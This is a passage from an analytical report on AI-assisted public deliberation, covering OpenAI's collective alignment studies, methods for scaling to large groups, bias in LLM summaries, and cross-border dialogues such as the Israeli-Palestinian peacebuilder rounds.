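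OpenAI also found it hard to produce one result for a divided group. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. They lost the votes because there were few of them, and bridging agreement, like group-aware consensus, doesn't protect a minority spread across all the groups. Generative Social Choice reports several positions instead of one.

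### Was it publicity?

The strongest reason to suspect that the programme was for show is that OpenAI promised only to learn from the experiments, even though it listed "participation washing", or consulting people for appearances, among the things that can undermine a democratic process. A journalist at the technology news site VentureBeat, who had heard about the next stage from one of OpenAI's public relations staff, asked whether the effort was more than a "PR stunt" by a company facing scrutiny from regulators. The new Collective Alignment team, which was to build public input into OpenAI's models, had two members at the time. One of them, Tyna Eloundou, conceded that many people would call the team's goal a "moonshot".

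But OpenAI also did things that a pure publicity exercise wouldn't need. It required the teams to publish their code, and it publicised findings that reflected badly on its own software. It had said openly that the results weren't binding, so participants had no grounds to expect a binding decision. The grants can be both useful research and good publicity, but whether they gave the public any influence depends on what OpenAI did afterwards.

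### The 2025 study and the Model Spec

OpenAI writes its rules for models in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a major update in February 2025, mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August, OpenAI published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025), and said it would change the document as a result.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared the rankings.

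People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as broad agreement with its rules, but it warns that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that data rather than the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

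A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, deferred others to later work, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief secondhand news report, says the changes affected the guidelines on political content.

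OpenAI's reasons for caution are clearer. Participants had judged each response separately, so they hadn't weighed the risk that looser rules would allow mass political manipulation, or how permitting erotica might affect children's safety. These concerns are reasonable, but they are also a reason for deliberation, since people can weigh such risks if they are told about them. OpenAI says more deliberation and expert input should come before bigger changes.

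The study was not a democratic process by OpenAI's 2023 definition, because participants didn't exchange opinions or deliberate, and OpenAI's staff made the decisions. It didn't use the methods of Collective Dialogues, Democratic Fine-Tuning or Recursive Public, although OpenAI had planned in 2024 to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to the most basic rules, so public input has the least influence on those.

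Unlike the ten grants, the study gave the public's answers a way to influence a document that shapes a product. It is therefore more like Anthropic's adoption of one public principle for Claude than like anything the grantees achieved.

### CoVal and the reasons behind preferences

OpenAI reused the 2025 study in January 2026, when *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the participants' roughly 15,000 criteria for good and bad responses to 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers present CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

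They tested the criteria with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before, on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted which response an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the group's average ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. So the criteria predict a group's preferences fairly well but are a poor guide to any one member's.

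The shorter version also shows where deliberation is missing. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the chatbot to discuss the economics without moral commentary, while others wanted it to discuss gender equality. The shorter version includes an instruction to mention gender equality. Language models and human reviewers selected it using the participants' ratings, and the two sides had no chance to persuade each other.

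## Does the method still work as the number of people grows?

Software can take in the opinions of thousands of people, but researchers have not yet shown that an AI-mediated deliberation among 1,000 people works as well as one among five. The larger the group, the more the software has to leave out, and unusual opinions are the easiest to lose.

### The cost of reading everyone

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote 65 words each on average. At 240 words a minute, a member of a group of five can read the other four opinions in about a minute. In a group of 1,000, reading the other 999 would take about four and a half hours. In a town of 100,000 people, it would take about 450 hours, or 11 working weeks.

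An AI mediator removes this burden by condensing what people wrote. The machine's statements averaged 126 words in the contest with human mediators. That means reducing 325 words to 126 for five people, and it would mean reducing 65,000 words to 126 for 1,000 people, a ratio of more than 500 to one. Participants wouldn't have to read any more than before, but a paragraph has room for only a few ideas, so it would leave out most people's particular reasons.

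### What a sample can't replace

A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so organisers who only want to know what the whole public thinks gain little by asking more people.

A larger sample helps much more when the goal is to learn what a minority thinks. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population will have about ten members, and the margin of error for ten people is about 31 points. If six of the ten support a proposal, support in the whole minority could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of its members.

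A random sample would need 100,000 people to get the margin of error for the 1% minority down to 3 points. Organisers can use a smaller sample if they recruit extra members of a minority they can identify in advance, such as wheelchair users, but they can't identify people who share only an unusual opinion until those people say what they think.

Using a sample also doesn't give everyone else the experience of taking part, which is Lafont's central objection to mini-publics. Publishing what the sample said may not be a good substitute, since people in the Habermas Machine control experiment who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't move closer to agreement.

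### When nobody sees most of the statements

Polis avoids some of the compression by letting participants vote on one another's statements, but each votes on only a few. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, calculate that participants in the Uber conversation voted on about 5% of the 197 statements on average. This is probably too low, because their average of about 10.6 votes comes from dividing the votes among all 4,844 registered participants, including the thousands who hardly voted. Moats and Tseng's smaller count of participants gives about 27 votes each, or 14% of the statements.

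That share shrinks as a conversation grows, because more people write more statements but don't each cast more votes. Suppose that 16 in every 100 participants submit one statement, and that everyone casts 28 votes on statements chosen at random:

| | 1,000 participants | 100,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 160 | 16,000 |
| Votes per statement | 175 | 175 |
| People who voted on both of any two statements | About 31 | About 0.3 |

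The software can estimate the popularity of each statement equally well in both conversations. In the larger one, however, it can rarely tell directly whether two popular statements have the same supporters, which it needs to know to choose a fair list. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, a list of the most popular statements will contain only statements from the first set.

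Halpern and colleagues define a fair list using justified representation, a standard from research on electing committees. If *n* people choose a list of *k* statements, then in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all agree with the same statement, at least one member must agree with something on the list. With 1,000 people and ten statements, the standard applies to groups of at least 100. It is a weak standard, since the other 99 members of a group of 100 may agree with nothing on the list. A stronger version entitles larger groups to more statements.

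Researchers have proved that a site can't practically guarantee even the weak standard if it decides in advance which statements to show people. In the worst cases, the number of voters it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements multiplies the voters needed by at least 2,048. The site instead has to use earlier votes to choose the most promising statements to show newcomers.

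Halpern and colleagues designed an adaptive method with a guarantee, but it is impractical in the worst case. Their formula gives about two billion voters for choosing 5 statements out of 100, with 20 votes per person and a 95% chance of success.

Real opinions are easier to work with than the worst case. The researchers tested a version of the method that needs fewer votes on 13 Polis conversations with 87 to 1,000 voters, each casting 20 votes. In 83% of cases, it passed a test that guarantees the stronger standard. Choosing the most popular statements passed in only 62%, even with access to every vote. The researchers had to fill in missing votes with predictions, and they removed statements that more than 60% of people supported because those made the task too easy.

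An adaptive method has its own drawbacks. Early voters influence what later voters see, and a statement submitted near the end may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover it.

### Writing several statements instead of one

Language models can also write statements that no participant proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), one of the projects OpenAI funded, uses a model to produce a short list of statements, each expressing the view of a different part of the public, so the software doesn't have to find one text that suits everybody.

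Their standard is balanced justified representation. Organisers divide *n* people into *k* blocs of equal size and assign one statement to each bloc. The list meets the standard if no group *S* and alternative statement *a* satisfy all three of these conditions for any rating *θ*:

- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *θ* for every member *i*, so they all rate the alternative at least *θ*.
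- *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every member *i*, so they all rate their assigned statement, *ω*(*i*), lower than *θ*.

With 100 people and five statements, suppose 20 people would all say that some unwritten statement captures their view "excellently". Then at least one of those 20 must be in a bloc whose statement captures that person's view at least that well.

To build the list, the software looks for a statement and a group of *n*/*k* people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It assigns those people to the statement and repeats the search with everyone who is left. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list meets the standard if the language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can write the best possible statement for any set of people.

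The second task becomes harder as the group grows, since the model has to take in everyone's opinions at once. If it can look at only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of attempts it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of people. However, this worst case happens only when opinions have no pattern at all. If opinions have some structure, such as varying mainly along a few dimensions, the model can work from a random sample whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

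The sample size grows with the number of statements in the list, *k*, in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)), where *d* measures how complicated the pattern of opinions is and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. For five statements, opinions that vary along three dimensions (*d* = 4) and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. For ten statements, the sample would have to be more than 16 times as large.

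With *n* people and a list of *k* statements, a group needs *n*/*k* members to have a claim to a statement, so protecting a 1% minority would require 100 statements. At 65 words each, they would take 27 minutes to read, which brings back the problem of too much reading. A better model can't remove this trade-off between protecting small minorities and keeping the list short, because it follows from the definition of fairness.

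#### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 with 100 US residents, selected to match the population in gender and 2020 vote. They typically spent 26 minutes writing about abortion, compared with a limit of five minutes in Bakker and colleagues' 2022 study. OpenAI's GPT-4o then produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship.

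Another 100 people, who had not contributed opinions, rated the statements. The team then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating lower than "well".

This is good evidence that statements based on 100 people's opinions can describe the views of people outside that group. It isn't evidence of consensus, because the statements contradict one another and the team matched people to statements after seeing their ratings. The method had only a small advantage over a simpler one. When the team gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five representative statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings.

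The pilot also shows that a list of five statements can leave out small groups. Five participants felt that a statement calling for a ban on abortion in all cases, produced by the simpler method, captured their view "exceptionally". None of them rated their assigned statement that highly. They would have needed 20 people to have a claim to a statement on the list.

The language model fell short of the perfect one in the proof, and its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. It wrote good statements for a given set of people but was poor at identifying people who could agree, so the team used clustering to find groups of at most 20. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* attributes these small groups to the limit on how much text a model can take in, but Fish and colleagues' experience suggests that raising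 the limit wouldn't have been enough.

In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors. If every prediction is within one point of the truth and the model writes the best possible statements, a group's members may rate their statements up to two points lower than the original guarantee promises. On the pilot's scale, that is the difference between "excellently" and "well". If the model finds statements with only 80% of the possible supporters, a group has to be 25% larger for the guarantee to cover it.

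Boehmer and colleagues tested the new version on drug reviews and on Polis statements from Bowling Green. It beat four alternatives, but the groups had only 41 to 80 members, and GPT-4o estimated the members' satisfaction because the team couldn't ask them.

### How faithful are AI summaries of large groups?

Most consultations that use language models ask for an ordinary summary, which comes without any guarantee. Even supporters such as Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that models often under-represent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this bias in the most detail, using summaries of 1,000 opinions.

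The study also varied the number of opinions. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their views on each of ten questions, then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of the answers. Average scores for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and usefulness for policy rose until the models had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models do not make use of larger sets.

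A more favourable reading is that the first 100 answers to a question probably contain most of the common opinions, so the next 200 mainly repeat them and give a good summary little to add. The scores also don't directly measure what a summary loses. Ten opinions should be easier to summarise faithfully than 100, yet summaries of ten scored lower, perhaps because they contained less detail.

A small model gave these scores. The researchers collected 4,500 people's judgements of 750 summaries and trained the model on 80% of them. On the rest, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The 750 summaries covered ten questions and five models, with three attempts each, which leaves room for only five different numbers of opinions, starting with 10, 20 and 30. So people probably judged summaries of a few dozen opinions,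 and the scoring model extrapolated from those to 300 and 1,000.

The evidence on minorities is stronger because the researchers compared two groups' scores for the same summaries. On tariffs, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them had representativeness scores up to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. On the question of how AI is changing people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers divided people at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

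They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, which were under-represented by 0.03 to 0.04. Fewer than one in ten people both felt they were in the minority and held one of these unusual opinions. One person who felt in the minority had written only that more data on tariffs was needed, while another, who didn't, had argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. An organiser who checks a summary only with people who say they are in the minority will therefore miss most of the unusual arguments.

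#### Can better methods fix this?

One way to reduce the bias is to have the model estimate how common each opinion is before it writes. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions but works less consistently in smaller models.

Another approach is to give the model fewer opinions to summarize. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) tests software that first classifies all the opinions and then selects a small, balanced subset for the model. Summaries of the subset reflected the diversity of opinion better than summaries of the full set. The opinions included product reviews and social media posts, so the result may not apply to political arguments, where people's reasons are harder to classify.

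Checking a summary is also harder when the group is large. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), researchers had to rewrite their instructions repeatedly until the model's labels reached 0.7 agreement with their own, and the remaining errors could carry over into later steps. Governments are already trying such tools, and *When Models Disagree* (2026) mentions a pilot in which the US health department analysed public comments. It also cites an argument that human oversight is not enough if the overseers can't detect errors in how much space each view gets. An official can confirm that somebody made each point in a summary without noticing that half of it covers the views of 5% of people.

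Participants could do some of the checking themselves, since they know what they wrote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics repeatedly call for people to be able to trace and contest how the software represented their contribution. With 1,000 participants, this would require linking every claim in the summary to the opinions behind it.

### Could the Habermas Machine serve very large groups?

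Tessler and colleagues write that the machine "in principle could mediate deliberation among very large groups". They see the main technical limits as how many people the platform can serve at once and how much text the models can take in. The second limit rose about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

They are probably right that the machine could process the text. A thousand opinions are about as long as a short novel, which current models can take in. The simulated election would need 16,000 predicted scores instead of 80 to choose among 16 drafts, but that only requires more computing. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* objects that the builders would have to train a reward model for every participant, but the machine uses one reward model for everybody and gives it each person's written opinion.

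Tessler and colleagues overstate the machine's advantage for moderately sized groups, though. They say a human mediator couldn't combine even 20 opinions, but 20 opinions of 65 words each take about five minutes to read.

The harder problem is whether a large group would accept the result. If each person independently had a 90% chance of accepting a statement, all five members of a small group would accept it 59% of the time, but all 100 members of a larger group would accept it less than once in 30,000 attempts. The larger group would have to accept less than unanimity, or the machine would have to remove anything someone might object to, which could produce the bland statements that Tessler and colleagues warn about.

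Writing more drafts may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the machine's method on groups with fewer than five opinions and found no clear improvement with more drafts. A small model wrote the statements and other models judged them, so the test is only weak evidence about the original machine.

No study in this field has randomly assigned people to AI-mediated deliberations of different sizes. In the existing tests, a model takes over the judging when the number of opinions is largest:

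| Study | Opinions behind each result | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | About 5 | The members themselves |
| Fish and colleagues | 100, in groups of up to 20 | 100 other people |
| Boehmer and colleagues | 41 to 80 | GPT-4o |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Up to 1,000 | A model trained on people's ratings |

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is already hard to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions, for example to see whether the model invented some of them. They propose seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, combine the results in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, and each step would involve only ten texts.

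This is a sensible design, but nobody has tested it, and distortions too small to notice at one table could build up across levels and change which side the final statement favours. In the experiments, the critiques raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36. If the same shift in the odds happened at all three levels, the minority's weight would rise from 0.29 to about half. If each level instead cut the minority's weight by a fifth, it would fall from 0.29 to 0.15.

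## Does it work across countries and between hostile groups?

Software has collected and compared opinions about AI from people in more than 70 countries, but most international trials consulted each country separately. In the best-documented trial between people on opposite sides of a war, Israelis and Palestinians supported the same statements by large majorities. But only about 120 people took part in the joint round, and all of them were already working for peace.

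| Trial | Where | Participants | Contact between countries or sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forums on AI, 2023 and 2024 | Nine countries | 1,545 and 887 | They talked in small groups, probably within each country |
| UN youth conversations, 2020–2022 | Bhutan, Pakistan, Timor-Leste | More than 30,000 | None |
| Global Dialogues | More than 70 countries | Thousands | They voted on one another's answers |
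| Israeli–Palestinian dialogue, 2024 | Israel, the West Bank and Gaza | About 120 in the joint round | They voted on one another's translated answers |

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has held three Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality and drew more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. The next two were about AI. The forums follow Fishkin's Deliberative Poll, and the small groups meet by video on Stanford's platform, where software replaces the moderator, queuing speakers and prompting quiet people to talk.

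In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with people and give advice, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports Meta's headline result that a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact. In the United States, this became a majority view only after the forum, rising from 49.8% to 54.4% of 393 participants, a net change of about 18 people, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*.

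A company that sells AI products has an interest in this result, and the analysts weren't independent of the method either. Fishkin himself contributed to the full analysis, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

The third forum, in October 2024, moved to countries that AI companies consult less often. Meta lists 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and how far these should adapt to each person, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). That averages about 177 people per country, which is few for a country like India, whose constitution recognises 22 languages.

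Each discussion group in the 2023 forum probably drew its members from a single country, because people in a video discussion need a common language and the four countries have different main languages. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* also describes the results as the views of each country's public before and after deliberation. This design can show whether Brazilians and Germans reach similar conclusions, but it doesn't require them to answer each other's objections.

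### Youth conversations and Global Dialogues

At the end of 2020, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) opened online conversations in Bhutan, Pakistan and Timor-Leste, and deliberately kept them separate. It asked young people what their own government should do to make the country a better place to live during and after Covid. Participants could suggest ideas and vote on those of others in their own country. UNDP reports that members of parliament in each country received the results.

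The Computational Democracy Project's *Youth Conversations in Bhutan, Pakistan, Timor Leste* describes a Polis case with more than 30,000 participants. UNDP's report for 2020–2021 gives a much lower figure, "more than 19,312". The larger total probably includes a second round, on climate change, which ran from late 2021 to early 2022. UNDP sent over 10 million text messages to people aged 15 to 19, so even the larger total is only about three participants per thousand messages.

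The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs the Global Dialogues on AI, which come closer to an international conversation. CIP's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes thousands of participants in more than 70 countries, and CIP publishes the data for anyone to use. Participants answer questions on Remesh and vote on some of one another's answers, so a Kenyan can vote on an answer from South Korea but can't ask its author to explain it.

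Comparing countries in such data is difficult because even 5,000 participants would average only about 70 per country, too few for a reliable national figure. *Beyond the Hype*, an entry in a 2025 contest to build something with the data, attributes differences in how countries see AI to prosperity, digital readiness, capacity for innovation and trust in institutions. This may be right, but these four factors tend to occur together, so comparing national averages can hardly show which one matters.

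People from many countries can also deliberate together directly. A global assembly on climate and food security had just completed its "transnational dialogue sessions" in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Assemblies are small, though, and the Global Dialogues reach more people by requiring much less of each participant.

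### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Andrew Konya, the Remesh co-founder who led Collective Dialogues, used a similar method during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes his team's work between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian peace organisations. The team calls the work a case study rather than research because they had little opportunity to run controlled comparisons.

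The first three rounds kept the groups apart. Israeli Jews went first, because whoever did so had no assurances about the others, and the organisers thought the more powerful side should take that risk. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza went second, and Palestinian citizens of Israel third. About 100 people took part in these rounds. The fourth brought all three groups together online. Each round had four steps:

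1. Participants anonymously answered open questions on Remesh and voted on some of one another's answers. Remesh predicted the missing votes.
2. Software picked out answers that seemed to have support in every group.
3. GPT-4 combined these into short statements, and native speakers corrected them.
4. All participants voted on every statement, with no predicted votes.

In the second step, the team measured a statement's support by its lowest level of agreement in any group, as in Collective Dialogues. This measure can eliminate a good statement if the software wrongly predicts that one small subgroup, such as older religious women, would reject it. So the team also used the algorithm behind X's Community Notes, which estimates a statement's support after accounting for which side its voters are on.

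#### Red lines

In the separate rounds, participants named "red lines", meaning things they would not do themselves and things they would not accept from the other side. Among Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, each of the top three red lines that one group set for the other was similar to one the other group had set for itself. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had named talk of deporting Palestinians as one of their own red lines.

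Other matches were looser. Palestinians would not accept support for the war on Gaza or for the Israeli army, and the team paired this with an Israeli position against harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli could easily hold that position and still support the army. The team says the pairs aren't equivalent, and it used them mainly to build enough trust for the joint round.

Between rounds, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers met to discuss the results. One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people at the meeting worried that this would stop anyone from explaining why it happened. They eventually agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant describing its causes. This is the clearest case in the study of people working through a disagreement, and it happened in a conversation. Votes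 on the original sentence would have shown that people disagreed, but not that they understood "justifying" differently.

#### What the three groups agreed on

The joint round produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. These are some of them:

| Statement | Lowest agreement in any of the three groups |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
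| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

All five demands to world leaders had at least 90% support in every group, and the messages to the region had at least 84%. These percentages are the lowest results among the published statements, not thresholds a statement had to pass. If the three groups were equal in size, 84% would mean six or seven dissenters in a group of 40.

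Some of this agreement was on specific positions. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages had about as much support as the general condemnation of violence. Participants also ranked the five demands, with one point for first place and half a point for second. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, so at least 76% of participants must have put it first, averaged across the groups. Even the message about the occupation, a contested position with the least support of the ten, had 84% support.

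However, none of the published statements covers the hardest questions, such as Jerusalem, refugees or where a border would run. The joint round covered other topics too, but Konya's team published only statements intended for outside audiences, because opponents could use the results to deepen divisions. Readers therefore can't count the proposals that failed.

Like Polis's group-aware consensus, the scoring gave each group equal influence whatever its size. Treating Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group therefore gave the two Palestinian groups together two-thirds of the weight in the rankings. The organisers chose three groups for the good reason that Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either side.

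#### How hostile were the groups?

Although their societies were at war, the participants were civil society peacebuilders who had volunteered. Such people are unusually likely to support a ceasefire or recognise the other side's trauma. Konya's team warns against treating the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general, who may be more entrenched.

The result still had some value, because trust had frayed even among peacebuilders after 7 October, and the team says many people doubted a constructive joint dialogue was possible. The study shows that people who already wanted peace could agree on a text in wartime, within a few months, but it's weak evidence about reconciling enemies. The team also didn't measure how much participants agreed beforehand, so the process may have revealed existing agreement.

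#### Working in three languages

In the joint round, people wrote in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic or English, and Google Translate translated each answer for everyone else during the dialogue. Nobody had time to check these translations before people voted on them. Native speakers reviewed the final statements, which protects participants from endorsing a mistranslated text, but an answer could still have lost support early because the software translated it badly.

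The team also tested how best to instruct GPT-4. Native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic compared sets of statements without knowing how the team had produced each one. Both groups preferred the statements GPT-4 wrote when its instructions and examples were in their language. An organiser who develops a system in English and only translates its output would probably represent speakers of other languages less well.

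### The UN's dialogues in countries at war

The UN has used Remesh in its peace work since 2020. By early 2025 it had held more than 60 dialogues in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Lebanon, according to Konya's team. In Libya, the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used the dialogues during ceasefire negotiations. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace organisation, says UN officials can consult up to 1,000 people at once in their own languages and dialects.

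The first large consultation, in Yemen in 2020, involved more than 500 people writing in Yemeni Arabic, according to *AI & PEACEMAKING*. Software let the UN envoy's office follow the answers as they came in and compare them across demographic groups. Participants saw some of one another's answers, so some may have read views from rival parts of the country.

The UN dialogues had a different purpose from the Israeli–Palestinian one. A mediator asked civilians questions and used their answers in talks with the warring parties. Those parties didn't draft or endorse anything on the platform, so the dialogues are evidence about consulting civilians during a war, not about getting enemies to agree.

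Supporters hope such tools will speed up peace agreements without excluding the public, according to *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*. That would be hard to show, because leaders with armies and foreign backers decide whether to sign. Much of the published evidence also comes from people involved in the work. For example, Konya co-wrote two of the papers on the UN's work that his team cites.

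CMI's own work in Yemen, from January to March 2025, was closer to interviewing. Young people sent their views to a chatbot on WhatsApp, and an AI tool extracted the main points. CMI (2025) says this helped it overcome security risks, poor infrastructure and the country's division, and presents the method as a complement to in-person meetings. *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) gives a longer account of a consultation of this kind, but Kufus advises CMI and used to work in the UN unit that developed the digital dialogues.

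### Who was missing?

The people most obviously missing are those without internet access. Bhutan's climate round, part of the UNDP project, shows how this can distort a sample. According to the Bhutan Centre for Media and Democracy's *Findings from the Youth Conversations Platform* (2022), 62% of the 7,069 respondents lived in towns and 64% were male, while 69% of the country's population worked in agriculture. The Centre calls its exercise a poll, not a research study, and warns that it may have excluded people who were offline.

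The most divisive of the 37 proposals was a ban on importing nappies and sanitary pads, meant to encourage biodegradable ones made in Bhutan. It had 80% support in a sample that was nearly two-thirds male. Among people aged 16 to 24, 22% of women opposed the ban, compared with 18% of men, so giving the sexes equal weight would change the total very little. But most of the burden would fall on women, and counting votes equally does not account for that.

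In Timor-Leste, organisers took tablets to young people and translated the software, but the project still reached mainly those in the capital. UNDP's *Empowering Timor-Leste's Youth* (2024) reports that its online work was "failing to reach" young people elsewhere, who often lacked smartphones, internet access and digital skills. UNDP then sent a bus to schools and local offices, where 188 young people discussed unemployment and other subjects directly with 23 decision-makers over five sessions. The sessions included people the platform had missed, but reached about 1% as many people as the first online round in the three countries.

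People living through war have other reasons not to take part. Only a third of the participants in Yemen's 2020 consultation were women. UNRCCA, the UN's centre for preventive diplomacy in Central Asia, reports that young people from Central Asia and Afghanistan who tried Remesh at a UN event worried about the security of their information. The Israeli–Palestinian dialogue was anonymous because of such worries, but people who fear surveillance may not trust a promise of anonymity. The West Bank and Gaza also have no representative online panel from which to draw a sample.

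Organisers have tried these methods on people of many nationalities, but mostly on those who were online and willing to take part. They have rarely put people from different countries into one conversation, and the most divided group to share one was made up of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Konya's team suggests having a varied group of volunteers write statements online, then having a representative sample, including people in refugee camps and rural areas, vote on them by telephone or in person. That would show whether the wider publics on both sides accept what their peacebuilders agreed on.

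## Does the agreement survive hard choices, time and bad faith?

Whether the agreement survives these pressures is mostly unknown. People in these trials usually agreed to things that required little sacrifice, organisers measured the agreement within days or weeks, and few participants had much to gain by cheating. A decision that shifted money or power would be a harder test.

### What did people agree to give up?

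The statements with the highest support have something in common. If they cost anything, someone other than the typical voter pays.

| Statement | Support | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: the government should respond to Uber by improving taxis | About 95% | Taxi companies and their regulator |
| Bowling Green: consider the effect of new developments on traffic | 97% | Developers, if anyone |
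| Bowling Green: officials connected to a project should not vote on it | 96% | A few officials |
| Bowling Green: the city's utility should offer internet service to homes | 96% | The statement doesn't say |
| Collective Dialogues: update the chatbot policy regularly | 85% | Nobody in particular |
| Collective Dialogues: the chatbot gives scientific information but no diagnosis or treatment advice | 63% | People who want medical advice from a chatbot |

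The Bowling Green percentages leave out people who passed. They come from Connor's vote counts for the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Most of the ten are specific, and one names the road that needs better traffic flow. But none mentions a tax, a charge or any other loss to ordinary residents. Residents voted 606 to 25 for the utility to extend its internet service, without learning whether their bills would rise to pay for it.

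Support for a statement may fall when it takes something away from the people voting on it. A common hypothesis is instead that support falls as statements become more specific. Some evidence fits this, since participants in Recursive Public agreed on most priorities for AI but on far fewer statements about how a chatbot should handle local law and culture. But the statements on the Bowling Green list are specific, and almost everyone liked them. Specific statements often take something away from voters, which would explain why the two hypotheses are easy to confuse.

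None of these trials tested either hypothesis, because none randomly assigned people to different versions of the same proposal. A simple experiment could randomly assign 500 residents to vote on "The utility should offer internet service to homes" and another 500 to vote on the same sentence with "and add $5 a month to every household's bill". With groups of that size, a drop in support of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. A third version could separate the two explanations by adding detail without adding a cost, such as the name of the first neighbourhood to get the service.

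Another way to make choices harder is to limit how much people can support. On Polis, a person can agree with every statement, so agreeing with one never means giving up another. Rankings force some comparison, but participants in the trials that used them didn't have to give up much. Members of Habermas Machine groups ranked drafts on a single question, and the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders ranked five demands, all of which world leaders could in principle meet.

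Inclusive.AI, an OpenAI-funded project, came closer by giving people voting tokens to spread across many statements. Suppose a town can afford one project, and 90 of 100 residents approve of a new park, 80 of road repairs and 60 of a night bus. The park wins an approval vote. But if each resident has ten tokens and the 60 who want the bus spend eight each on it, the bus gets 480 of the 1,000 tokens, and it wins if the rest are split evenly between the park and the roads. Unlike a list of popular statements, the result reflects how much people care.

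Organisers can therefore fix much of this weakness by putting costs in the wording and limits on the ballot. But the costs in a survey are still hypothetical. A resident who accepts a $5 charge there may answer differently if the council has promised to carry out the result.

### How long do changed views last?

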